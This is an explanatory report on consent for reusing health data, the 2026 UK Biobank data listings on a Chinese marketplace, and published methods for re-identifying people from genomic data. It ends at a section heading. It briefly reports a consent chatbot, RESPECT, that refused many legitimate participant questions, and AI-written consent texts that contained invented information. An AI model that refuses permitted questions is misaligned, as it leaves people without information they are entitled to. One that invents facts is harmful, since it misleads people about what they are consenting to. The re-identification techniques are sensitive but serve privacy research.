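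In the CHRIS study, only 22 of 13,393 participants changed a consent choice between 2011 and 2018. Nearly all had initially agreed to sharing, 99.7% with research partners and 98.6% through databases. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who work on the study, see this as proof that giving people control doesn't leave researchers short of data. They are probably right about CHRIS, where people enrol face to face with staff who speak the local dialect.

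A low rate of change is weak evidence that people remain content. In the Australian project, 282 people made 1,785 changes, and about 60% of changes on the main website came within an hour of the first answer. Four-fifths of changes turned an "unsure" into a yes or a no, which looks more like people finishing the form than reconsidering their answers. Later changes clustered around reminders. In the week after they received their test results, 42 people made 202 changes, and 43 people made 219 after an email warned that the website would close. People did not visibly respond to news of a large data breach at a telecommunications company. They seem to revisit their choices when the project gives them a reason to log in.

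Surveys suggest that many people would like to revisit their consent after giving it. In a Canadian study described in *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing*, 80% wanted to review a general consent periodically. Wallace and Miola cite a finding that biobank participants' preferences when they join do not reliably predict their views years later.

However, people who want to review their choices may not do so. *Digitally engaging participants in cancer clinical trials*, published in April 2026, reports that 899 of 2,221 people in an American cancer biobank study joined an optional online portal, and that 361 completed its first set of questions. The portal was for messages and surveys rather than consent, but dynamic consent also depends on people logging in. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, a June 2026 paper, reports that the effects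 of dynamic consent on engagement and decisions remain mixed.

### Choosing how to be asked

People who are asked for consent too often may start to agree or refuse out of habit, a problem researchers call consent fatigue or routinisation. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) tested a remedy called meta consent, in which people decide in advance how they want to be asked. For each kind of data or research, a person picks one of four settings: refuse everything, ask about every project, ask only about broad categories, or allow everything. The researchers' app then estimated how many requests those settings would bring and how far they would limit research.

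In 2016 Ploug and Holm tried the app on 221 Danish adults, who chose as follows:

| | Never | Ask every time | Ask about broad categories | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic patient record | 0.5% | 40.7% | 17.6% | 41.2% |
| Public research | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| International research | 3.2% | 54.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Private commercial research | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

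Hardly anyone refused outright to share their data. People disagreed about whether they should be asked, and twice as many wanted a say in each commercial project as in each public one. Danish law let researchers use anonymised health data without consent, so these consent settings would have given people more control than they had.

The median user spent under four and a half minutes in the app, including about 30 seconds on the page about types of research. More than three-quarters called the choices easy to understand, but the researchers did not test whether they had understood them. Users also never received the requests they had signed up for, and some of the 62% might have changed their setting after getting many messages from drug companies.

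### What people remember, and what they want to know about AI

Better settings don't help people who have forgotten what they agreed to. In one study in the review of biobank participants, 54% could not say whom they had allowed to share their data. In another, only 31.6% knew they could withdraw. Nearly all the All of Us volunteers knew this when quizzed on joining, so forgetting probably explains part of the gap, though the studies also differed in other ways.

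Most research on what people want to be told about AI concerns tools that doctors use on them, rather than models trained on their data. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, ran online discussion groups with 42 American patients. Twenty-eight thought it important that their care team tell them about every use of AI in their care, and 33 wanted some kind of label on AI software. The patients asked who made a tool, how well it had performed, what data had trained it and whether those data included people like themselves. The last two questions bear directly on pooled data, though the patients asked them as users of a model rather than as people whose data trained it. Four-fifths of the patients had at least a bachelor's degree. The discussions took place in late 2022, so views may well have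 shifted.

Davis, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data*, examined the problem of inference more directly. They interviewed 195 Canadians in 2021 and early 2022 about software that would infer a patient's social circumstances, such as housing or employment, from medical records instead of asking the patient. Most saw advantages. Some thought it would spare patients from repeating painful stories, and one participant suggested that it could help people with speech or language barriers. Participants also described consent as critical, yet some thought AI was unstoppable whatever they felt about it, much like the heart patient who told Pakianathan and colleagues that "there's no way around it". Agreement from someone who believes that refusal is pointless is weak consent, and a clearer form wouldn't fix that.

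### Software that explains the form

If staff lack time to explain genomic research properly, software might do it instead. In *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (2023), Savage, LoTempio and colleagues let families joining an American study of undiagnosed genetic conditions choose between talking to staff and using a chatbot. The chatbot followed a fixed script that an ethics board had approved, and people replied by choosing from prepared answers.

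The chat took a median of 44 minutes, including breaks, compared with 76 for a conversation with staff. By the end of 2022, 69% of the 54 families who chose the chat had reached a decision, compared with 51% of the 74 who chose to talk to staff. This comparison makes the chatbot look better than it was, because 28 families in the staff group were still going through the process. Researchers had lost touch with 10 of the chat families (19%) and 8 of the staff group (11%), so drop-out was higher with the chatbot.

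Chatbot users had to pass a ten-question quiz, which 59 people took. About three-quarters passed at the first attempt and another fifth at the second, after the chatbot had explained their mistakes. A member of staff contacted the two who failed twice. The most common error, made by seven people, was on whether they would benefit personally. The expected answer was that they might, but not necessarily. Four people got the question about risks wrong. None of the ten questions covered who else might use the genomes later. People who talked to staff took no quiz, and families chose their own method, so the results don't show which method taught people more. The chatbot's maker employed some of the researchers.

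A language model can answer questions that the developers of a scripted chatbot didn't foresee, but it may answer wrongly or answer questions it should leave alone, such as whether the person ought to take part. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a consent assistant that looks up approved study documents and filters out unsuitable questions. In tests, it refused 97% of 100 unsuitable questions, against 90% for the older model GPT-4. But it answered only 69% of 36 legitimate questions, while GPT-4 answered all of them. That is a serious fault in a tool meant to help people understand. The test concerned a study of cognitive impairment, and the answers were rated by five research staff, with no prospective participants using the assistant.

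Written forms show a similar trade-off. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, published in November 2026, compares 70 pairs of texts about targeted drug treatments. Invented information appeared in 27.1% of the AI texts and in none of the physicians'. Physicians left something out more often, in 20% of their texts compared with 8.6% of the AI texts, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI texts were also harder to read.

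In other tests, AI made forms simpler. GPT-4 lowered the median reading level from grade 13.9 to 8.9 in forms from 15 American academic medical centres, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of October 2026. The review also describes a Korean study of liver surgery, in which AI editing shortened the sentences but reviewers judged the descriptions of risk to be worse. *Artificial intelligence-simplified information to advance reproductive genetic literacy and health equity* (2025) describes a test on leaflets, which are less demanding than consent forms because nobody signs them. Researchers had four language models simplify 30 leaflets on reproductive genetic testing and asked 30 experts to check the results for accuracy.

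The best evidence that people's understanding can be improved comes from outside genomics. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review of September 2026, includes a randomised trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Patients who asked GPT-3.0 their questions understood the risks better than patients who had the usual consent process with a physician, and were about equally satisfied. But the risks of one well-known procedure are much easier to state than the future uses of a genome.

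*Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations* (2026) argues that generative AI is ill-suited to consent because it can stray from the wording an ethics board approved. Kauro is another scripted chatbot, so its developers have a rival product to promote, but the invented information in more than a quarter of the drug texts supports their argument. An expert can correct a written form once, before anyone reads it, but nobody can check every reply in a live conversation that way.

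### Telling people now or telling them later

Defenders and opponents of broad consent agree that nobody can understand a use that hasn't been invented yet. Defenders conclude that trustworthy oversight of each project matters more than such understanding. In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) defend this view against a strict form of dynamic consent in which participants are asked for permission before every study.

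They first reject the claim that study-by-study consent is better informed. Participants often can't repeat what researchers told them about even a single trial, so more notices may not add much understanding. And if broad consent could never be informed enough, researchers would have to turn away people who wanted to give it. The objection that broad consent is too poorly informed also applies to meta consent, which offers broad consent as one of its settings. Ploug and Holm reply that general information can support a general choice, and that anyone who finds it too thin can ask for more.

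To examine control, Bruns and Winkler imagine a man called Melvin who lets one study use his genetic data but refuses another, perhaps because he pressed the wrong button or has an unconscious preference for male scientists. They argue that respect for autonomy protects considered choices and doesn't oblige researchers to honour every whim. But the same argument would let researchers override a person's refusal to join a study, which they have to accept even if the reason is silly or there is none. Bruns and Winkler concede that the problem applies to informed consent in general, which weakens it as an objection to dynamic consent in particular.

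Supporters of dynamic consent also start from the fact that nobody can describe later uses in advance, but they conclude that researchers should tell people about a use once they can describe it. Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Consent*, add that broad consent may not remain valid if the rules change. The Swedish biobank LifeGene had already recruited many people on broad consent when the country's data inspectorate temporarily suspended it, judging that the consent did not describe the research well enough for forthcoming regulation. Mascalzoni and colleagues respond to the complaint about consent fatigue by saying that participants in CHRIS choose how, and how often, researchers contact them.

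Supporters of broad and dynamic consent disagree less than those labels suggest. Bruns and Winkler do not object to telling people about every study that uses their data, as long as researchers needn't wait for new consent each time. In the Australian project, 57.5% of respondents wanted that kind of notice. The two sides still disagree about people who ignore the notice. Broad consent keeps them in the study, while strict dynamic consent leaves them out. Since most people ignore optional pages, this rule would determine what happens to most of the data. Broad consent with notices seems better for ordinary research, provided that the oversight is real. For AI, the notice has to come before training starts, because leaving afterwards does not change a finished model.

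### Who is missing when researchers have to ask

Asking people also affects the science, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse or never reply. The resulting error, known as consent bias, depends on two things:

error = (share who do not agree) × (average among those who agree − average among the rest)

Suppose 10% of the people who agree have a certain disease, compared with 15% of everyone else. If 80% agree, the true rate is 11% and the database shows 10%. If only 34% agree, roughly the Australian figure for commercial use, the true rate is 13.3% and the database still shows 10%, however large it is.

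There is little direct evidence on the size of the difference. Haas and colleagues found that people who answered the optional questions resembled the other participants in their project in age, education and similar characteristics, which is more reassuring about who answers than about who says yes. Among couples who had contacted staff with worries about data, 19 people answered the questions, and 26.3% of their answers were yes, compared with 65.8% overall. Haas and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which Americans who favoured broad consent were more often male, white, older and well off. A database built only from willing people might overrepresent the same groups.

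How people are asked can skew the data before anyone makes a choice. Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danes, of whom 188 had no suitable phone or tablet, 407 declined and 221 finished. About 43% of those who finished had completed at least three years of university, compared with 21% of Danes aged 15 to 69. The contrast is exaggerated because the national figure includes teenagers too young to have a degree. Still, an app that reaches so many graduates would probably miss some of the people with the worst health. In CHRIS, older participants found the online platform harder to use, so the study kept its paper materials and lets people change their choices by telephone.

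## UK Biobank and the data listed for sale in 2026

UK Biobank, a British charity with aims similar to those of All of Us, let researchers download copies of its volunteers' individual records for twelve years, whereas All of Us keeps such records inside its own computing system. UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million people, and more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used them, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ editorial. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered some of the data for sale.

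### What volunteers agreed to

People joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010. They visited an assessment centre, answered questions about their health and lifestyle, and gave physical measurements and biological samples. They agreed that UK Biobank could follow their health through their medical records, and that university and company researchers anywhere in the world could use the data for health-related research in the public interest. The report of an oversight committee that investigated the listings sets out these terms (UK Biobank, 2026).

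UK Biobank uses broad consent in its usual form, with an access committee that reviews later projects. To get access, a research institution must show a record of genuine health research, describe its project and sign a contract that forbids it to pass the data on. The project doesn't need separate ethics approval. Participants get less in return than All of Us volunteers, because UK Biobank did not offer them individual results from the research.

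UK Biobank participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, at one of three levels. They can ask UK Biobank to stop contacting them, to stop both contacting them and collecting new information about them, or they can withdraw completely, which ends future use of their data and samples. About 10,000 people have asked for no further contact and about 2,000 have withdrawn completely since recruitment.

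### Whether the consent covers what came later

UK Biobank now holds far more about each person than it did in 2010.

| Addition | What participants had to do | Does the 2006–2010 consent cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist sensors | About 100,000 people wore one for a week | It matters less, because people could decline the sensor |
| Whole genomes | Nothing, as laboratories used stored samples | Yes, as health research on donated samples |
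| More medical records | Nothing | Yes, explicitly |
| AI training | Nothing | Yes as a purpose, but it leaves open what happens to the trained model |

The genomes stretch the original agreement most in practice, because sequencing 500,000 people was unaffordable when recruitment began. Public funders and four companies paid for the work from 2019. Those companies could use UK Biobank's new online research platform from late 2020, and everyone else could use it from September 2021. Participants had agreed to let companies use their data, but probably few expected companies to pay for the sequencing and get access first.

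Before genetic data on participants became available in 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank gave each research team only the data it needed to answer a stated question. It then began releasing broad datasets for exploratory work, which suit AI training much better. It didn't need new consent, because the original terms limited research by purpose, not by question.

UK Biobank's consent for using medical records is unusually clear compared with projects that use English GP records without asking each patient. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a privacy group's copy of official records, lists participants' informed consent as the legal basis for sending their NHS data to UK Biobank, and notes that NHS opt-outs do not apply. But a participant who later registers an NHS opt-out could easily assume that it stops this sharing too. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient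 data for research* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government approved adding coded GP records. This should double the recorded cases of conditions that GPs commonly handle, such as arthritis and dementia.

Training a model to predict disease is health research, so it falls within the purpose participants accepted. But the oversight committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on individual records to reproduce them. If so, publishing the model's weights might also release some of the data, which participants did not consent to. The committee asked for a faster review of this risk but did not test any model.

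The main weakness in the consent is therefore the assurances that came with it. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute points out, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, that from 2006 to 2021 participants were told researchers would receive only anonymised data. UK Biobank now calls the data pseudonymised, meaning that a code replaces each name and UK Biobank keeps the key. It accepts that someone could identify a participant by combining the data with other sources, though it says this would not be easy. The old assurance overstated the protection, and experiments on identifying people can test by how much.

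### Three listings in April

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say its data were on sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for individual sellers. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free, and some mentioned other databases, including All of Us. Three listings appeared to offer individual records from UK Biobank.

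UK Biobank gives each research project its own set of participant codes, so even a screenshot can show which project the data came from. By 17 April it had written to three Chinese institutions and notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It told the government on 20 April and its full board on 21 April, a week after the tip-off.

On 23 April, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told the House of Commons that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, official text). He said that Alibaba had removed the listings, and that UK Biobank had barred the institutions and, at the government's request, suspended all access to its platform. *More private health records of UK Biobank volunteers appear on Chinese website* (Devlin, 2026) reported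 further listings six days later.

Murray told MPs this was "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation", according to the Hansard debate record *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). The later investigation does not support that description. A postgraduate at one hospital had used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at another had used a registered researcher's account. Neither was registered on the project. Murray also stressed that participants had explicitly consented to their data being shared with researchers globally. Their consent covered only researchers whom UK Biobank had approved.

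### What the sellers had

| Source of the data, as far as UK Biobank could trace it | What the listing or sample contained | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | An offer of tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes; screenshots showed a subset | A postgraduate exported them with a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Computer code for extracting protein measurements, and a screenshot of a table with participant codes | Unexplained |
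| Tongji Hospital | A sample table with some health outcomes | A temporary employee exported them through a researcher's account |

The Chao-Yang case remains confusing. The hospital's lead researcher contacted the seller and examined a dataset, which UK Biobank then traced to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the participant codes in the listing's screenshot belonged to the Chao-Yang project.

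No complete list of the fields on sale exists. When MPs asked for one, Murray named types of data that UK Biobank's datasets might include: gender, age, month and year of birth, the date of the assessment visit, socioeconomic status, lifestyle, blood measurements, sleep, diet, work, mental health and health outcomes. He said that UK Biobank could not be sure what the listings contained, but some news reports repeated his list as a description of the stolen data.

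UK Biobank describes the data in all three cases as tables and reports no genomic data among them. Whole genomes were almost certainly not included, because researchers have never been able to download them. The older genetic data from 2016 and 2017 are harder to rule out, because researchers could download them for years. UK Biobank does not mention wrist-sensor readings either. "Sleep" on Murray's list could refer to a questionnaire answer, and he did not say that anyone had found sleep data in a listing.

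The statement that nobody bought the data is also less certain than it sounds, because it rests on what Alibaba told the government. Xianyu cannot transfer files, so sellers deliver them by other routes, such as an online storage service, and a private deal might leave no trace on the site. At least two parties did obtain participant data: the Chao-Yang researcher and a contractor that UK Biobank had hired to get samples from sellers.

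### What investigators have found since

The oversight committee reported on 4 June, and UK Biobank accepted all nine of its recommendations. The committee found that staff had taken too long to tell the board and the participants. It also admitted that its account of the exports relied heavily on what the hospitals said, little of which it could check independently, and that it did not know who the sellers were or who stood to gain.

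The committee was not fully independent of UK Biobank, which it was investigating. All five members already sat on UK Biobank's committees, and the secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives the committee interviewed. The committee did hire an outside risk expert, who concluded that UK Biobank might never have noticed the sale without the anonymous email. medConfidential complains, in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, that the committee published no analysis of how many users had downloaded data, or which data. UK Biobank had only recently received the platform's archived logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

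The ICO questioned UK Biobank, which answered by 5 May. The ICO's criminal investigators separately began looking into whether a third party had broken data protection law. The June report gave no result from either inquiry. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that outside specialists then examined the platform, and that on 22 October Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, announced that an independent security company had found it met the requirements. This finding is reassuring about the platform, but it doesn't cover copies of the data that have already left it.

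### Sending copies or bringing researchers in

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download the data and work on their own computers, which was normal at the time. Their institutions promised to keep the data secure and delete them when a three-year project ended. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

The alternative is a secure research environment, in which researchers log in to the custodian's system and analyse the data there. UK Biobank built one because whole genomes were too large to send out, and in 2024 made it the default for everything else. It marked its data files as non-downloadable but still let researchers export their results, which nobody checked first. The people behind the listings apparently altered the data and exported them as results.

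| Arrangement | What the custodian can promise | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers download copies | It vets users and binds them by contract | That it knows where the copies are, or that users have deleted them |
| Researchers work inside, with no check on exports | It can log their work and cut off access at once | That "results" contain no individual records |
| Researchers work inside, and someone checks exports | It inspects what leaves before it leaves | That no approved user will photograph a screen or share a login |

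Bodies that handle sensitive British data have long separated access to data from its release, according to *Trust without safeguards*, a BMJ article that calls UK Biobank an outlier. Researchers there work inside a secure system, and an independent reviewer checks their output before it leaves. UK Biobank claimed to follow the widely used "Five Safes" framework, which includes safe outputs, but it took "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications, which can happen long after a file has left.

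UK Biobank's first remedy was a limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring, as Collins, in *A message to our participants*, explained in April. A size limit stops someone exporting the whole database, but it would let a useful extract through. Suppose a table gives a seven-digit code and ten yes-or-no answers for each participant. With commas and line breaks, each row takes 28 characters:

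500,000 × 28 = 14 million characters, or about 14 megabytes

A checker has to look at what is in the file to catch the small table, because legitimate results from a study of millions of genetic variants can be many times larger.

UK Biobank has since adopted a stricter scheme, which Collins (2026) announced to researchers in *UKB-RAP*. At first, researchers would be unable to export anything from the reopened platform. Staff would then check a limited number of exports by hand until an automated system took over in early 2027. Checking every export by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, which helps explain the wait for automation, though UK Biobank had not bought the automated system when the data appeared on Xianyu. Model weights will probably be hard for any such system to check, because a file of weights has no rows of personal data to find, even if the model has memorised some.

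The platform did not reopen in September as planned. In October UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply NHS data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they may take off the platform.

Reopening the platform safely will not recover the copies of data already downloaded. About 1,200 projects still held downloaded data in April 2026, and some 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs after their contracts ended. Researchers have also published data by accident, usually by posting code online with participants' records attached. During a House of Lords debate on 28 April, Lord Clement-Jones quoted an Oxford academic who called the Xianyu sale the 198th known exposure since the previous summer, according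 to Hansard's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, said of such data that "once it's out there, you can't get rid of it" (Health Tech World's *UK private health records advertised for sale on Alibaba, government confirms*). This also makes complete withdrawal less effective, because UK Biobank can remove a person's data from its own platform but has to trust everyone with a copy to do the same.

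### How participants reacted

UK Biobank contacted about 425,000 people, leaving out those who had died, withdrawn, asked not to hear from it or could not be reached. It sent emails between 28 April and 1 May and posted the last letters on 7 May, two weeks after Murray's statement. Many participants therefore learned of the sale from the news, and UK Biobank found that this upset them more than anything else about its response.

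By 22 May it had received 1,716 calls and emails about the incident.

| Withdrawal requests by 22 May 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 158 |
| Changed their minds after talking to staff | 9 |
| Undecided or awaiting a reply | 109 |
| Total | 276 |

The confirmed withdrawals amount to about one in 2,700 of the people contacted. Most chose to withdraw completely. Earlier press reports that insurance companies had used the data led to 31 withdrawals. Reports about access by researchers in China led to 166, slightly more than the attempted sale had led to by late May.

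These figures are strong evidence that participants have not abandoned UK Biobank, but weaker evidence that they are content. Some may have thought leaving was pointless once copies were in circulation, and others may have stayed despite being angry because they valued the research. The count also stops only two weeks after the last letters went out. UK Biobank surveyed nobody for its report, and the committee interviewed only two participants, both identified by the charity's own head of participant engagement.

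### Watching researchers after they get access

UK Biobank monitored researchers after approving them. Institutions had to file annual reports declaring that they were following the rules, staff compared publications with the approved projects, and the company running the platform flagged unusual downloads afterwards. Yet a stranger's email, not these checks, revealed the listings. Most of the checks relied on institutions reporting honestly about themselves, so they could miss a borrowed login that a hospital didn't know about.

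Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that oversight should continue for as long as the data are in use, in proportion to the risk. They want logs of researchers' activity, institutions that answer for the activity recorded, and open communication with participants. The case for this is strong at UK Biobank because it relies on broad consent. Participants entrust later decisions about their data to a committee, which can't see how the data are used if oversight ends at approval.

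*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, published in *Nature*, accepts that remote analysis cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users. It calls for an international agreement that combines real-time audits with legal accountability and sanctions across borders. UK Biobank banned the hospitals and ended their projects. Those sanctions hurt an institution that wants to do research, but they may have little effect on a temporary employee who has already left. A legally binding agreement could reach that person, but it would require cooperation between governments that currently distrust each other.

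### Openness and nationality

The argument for keeping the data widely available begins with the research done with them, including work on the genetics of heart disease and on predicting dementia. The BMJ editorial, though highly critical of UK Biobank, reports more than 18,000 peer-reviewed publications. Closing access also disrupts research. The suspension stopped calculations midway, and researchers said it threatened thesis deadlines and funding milestones. UK Biobank later promised to extend every project by six months.

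Most of this supports open access to the data but not downloads. A qualified researcher in Nairobi or Toronto can study the same question inside a secure environment if the tools are available and computing is affordable. Researchers who study medical images objected to the 2024 change because the platform lacked the software they needed, and UK Biobank let them and certain others keep working on copies. About 200 institutions still had such exemptions in 2026. Better tools would remove much of the need for these exemptions, while a permanent right to copies would prolong the problem.

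Richard Tice, a Reform UK MP, asked the government to exclude Chinese researchers. There was some basis for this, since all three listings led to Chinese hospitals and British authorities have less power over people in China than over people in the UK. According to the BMJ editorial, intelligence officials had also raised concerns in 2025, after one in five successful applications came from China. UK Biobank already refuses institutions in countries under UK, US or EU sanctions, so excluding applicants by country would not be new.

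Murray refused to ban access from China. He said thousands of Chinese researchers had used the data safely since 2012, and that UK Biobank had earlier suspended Yale University over a data breach. The Yale suspension shows that a ban on China would leave the weakness in place, though it doesn't show that the risk is equal everywhere. Someone in Britain could borrow a login or export data unchecked just as easily. Participants had also agreed to let researchers use the data on the same terms wherever they worked. UK Biobank could narrow that access without breaking its promise to protect participants, but it would be changing the project they joined. A ban might also have done more immediate harm, since the person who alerted UK Biobank to the sale was apparently a researcher in China.

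## Experiments on identifying people in genomic and wearable data

UK Biobank's old assurance that researchers would receive only anonymised data matters for consent as well as for security. Neither the Common Rule nor HIPAA's privacy rule protects data that count as non-identifiable, and even the stricter GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data. As a result, people are often not asked for consent when their records are judged impossible to trace to them.

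US law makes it easy to treat DNA data as de-identified. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A Practical Path Toward Genetic Privacy* (2020) explains that HIPAA's safe harbor has become the standard de-identification method because it is simple, and that a holder may be able to release genetic data after removing the 18 listed identifiers. Since 2008, researchers have tested how well removing them protects people from being identified.

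### How few facts single a person out

Information theory measures the task in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of people who fit. To single out one person among 68 million, roughly the population of the UK, takes

log₂(68,000,000) ≈ 26 bits

Take a common genetic variant with two equally frequent forms, A and B. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a quarter of people are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB. Learning that someone is AA or BB gives two bits, and learning that they are AB gives one. The average is

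¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

Singling out one person takes 26 bits of information, and each variant provides 1.5 bits, so the bare minimum in principle is about 18 independent variants. Two unrelated people have a 3 in 8 chance of matching at one such variant, so a person would on average still match one or two strangers at all 18. With 30 variants, the expected number of matching strangers falls to about 0.00001. A consumer DNA test reads hundreds of thousands of variants, so hiding a few of them does very little to prevent identification.

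The same reasoning applies to medical records. In a database of 500,000 people born over 30 years, sex and month and year of birth divide participants into 720 groups of about 700. Knowing that someone has a diagnosis shared by one person in 100 narrows their group to about seven, and knowing a second, unrelated diagnosis that is just as rare usually narrows it to that person alone. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* makes a similar point about web searches, film ratings and social networks, where each person has so many recorded characteristics that few people share the same combination.

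To name the person behind a unique record in a database, someone needs a second source that links a name to the same traits, such as a genealogy website, a voter list or a company's customer file. In *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) call finding a unique pattern without a name "pseudo-reidentification". Many experiments on wearable data find unique patterns but don't link them to names.

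People in a genomic database can be identified by matching it with records that contain no genetic data. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* describes how researchers worked out the names of volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's genomes. The researchers used demographic details, voter lists and names left inside attached documents.

### From DNA to a name

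The first landmark study didn't try to name anyone. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, asked whether a known person's DNA was present in a pool. For each variant they compared two distances:

D = |person − general population| − |person − pool|

Suppose form A makes up 50% of copies in the general population and 51% in the pool, and the person has two copies of A, which counts as 100%. Then D = 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01. One such difference means nothing by itself, but if the pool is slightly closer than the general population to the person's genotype across hundreds of thousands of variants, the person is probably in the pool. In laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 200 people, Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

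Their result mattered because genetic studies used to publish tables showing how common each variant was among their patients. Someone who already had a person's genotype might learn from such a table that the person was in the group with the disease. NIH removed these tables from its open databases, although NHGRI noted that the method needs a detailed genotype from another source and yields a name only if that source is known. The comparison population must also closely match the pool in ancestry, or the test can give wrong results.

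NIH restored open access ten years later. In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), it judged the risk low for most studies and kept extra protection for those involving isolated populations or stigmatising traits. It also knew of no reported problems, according to *NIH reopens genomic database after investigating privacy concerns raised 10 years ago* (Becker's Hospital Review). The reversal was reasonable because anyone able to run the test already has the person's DNA data, which usually reveals more than the fact that they joined a study.

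In *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) inferred men's surnames from their Y chromosomes. Men usually inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their father, so relatives in the male line often share both. The researchers searched two free genealogy databases containing about 135,000 records and tested the method on 911 people whose surnames they knew. They estimated that for white American men it would give the right surname 12% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and no answer 83% of the time. About three in ten of the surnames it gave would therefore be wrong.

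A correct surname makes a man much easier to identify when combined with his year of birth and state of residence, both of which HIPAA allows in de-identified data. Those two facts alone typically matched at least 60,000 American men, and adding the surname cut the median to 12. Gymrek and colleagues then tried to identify ten Utah men from their genomes in public research databases. They identified five of the men and their families, nearly 50 people, and one person needed three to seven hours for each family. Utah made the task easier because families there are large and many take an interest in genealogy. The men's consent forms had warned that future techniques might identify them.

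Samani, Elliot and Brass (2017), in *Challenges in Genomic Privacy*, thought these findings less clear-cut than the publicity suggested. They estimated the risk for men in England and Wales as

risk = P(finding the surname) × 1 ÷ (number of men who have it)

A common surname such as Smith is almost certainly in a genealogy database but barely narrows the search, while a rare surname narrows it a great deal but may not be in the database. Even with 500,000 genealogy records, the highest risk of identification for any one genome was about 1.7%. That figure assumes the searcher knows nothing else about the person, and Samani and colleagues warn that attaching age and place could make identification much easier. The figure is therefore reassuring for a genome on its own, but it is a poor guide to the risk when a genome is joined to a medical record.

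Searches for relatives soon overtook surname searches, and they also work for women. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Erlich, Shor and colleagues analysed data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share great-great-grandparents and may never have heard of each other. The researchers based an earlier version, *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), on 600,000 people, and used family trees to estimate how far such a match would narrow the search.

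| What the searcher knows | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|
| A relative about as close as a third cousin | 850 |
| + home to within 100 miles | 369 |
| + age to within ten years | 33 |
| + sex | about 16 |
| Exact year of birth instead of the ten-year range | 1 or 2 |

Finding a relative narrows the search from 325 million Americans to 850, which supplies about 18.5 of the 28 bits needed to identify someone. These figures are averages from simulations, and real searches depend on how good the family records are. In 2018 five genealogists took four months to trace the man known as the Golden State Killer from a relative's profile, while volunteers in another case identified a dead woman within hours. Erlich and Shor worked for MyHeritage, which sells DNA tests, but the police cases support their result independently, because a standard forensic test confirmed the Golden State Killer's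 identity.

Genealogy searches can also identify people in research data. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes a 2018 study that found the surname of an anonymous female research participant through relatives who had uploaded their DNA to GEDmatch, a genealogy site. The same review cites an estimate that if a database covered 2% of a population, almost everyone in that population would have a third-cousin match. For Americans of European descent, such a database would need about three million people, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. People from groups that take fewer DNA tests are probably harder to trace.

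This weakens individual consent, because a volunteer who avoids every genealogy site can still become identifiable when a distant cousin joins one. Erlich and colleagues proposed that testing companies digitally sign their customers' files so that genealogy sites could reject profiles from other sources. They also noted that the US health department had rejected proposals to class whole genome sequences as identifiable when it revised the Common Rule. Their results make that position hard to defend on scientific grounds.

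### Heart signals, movement and glucose

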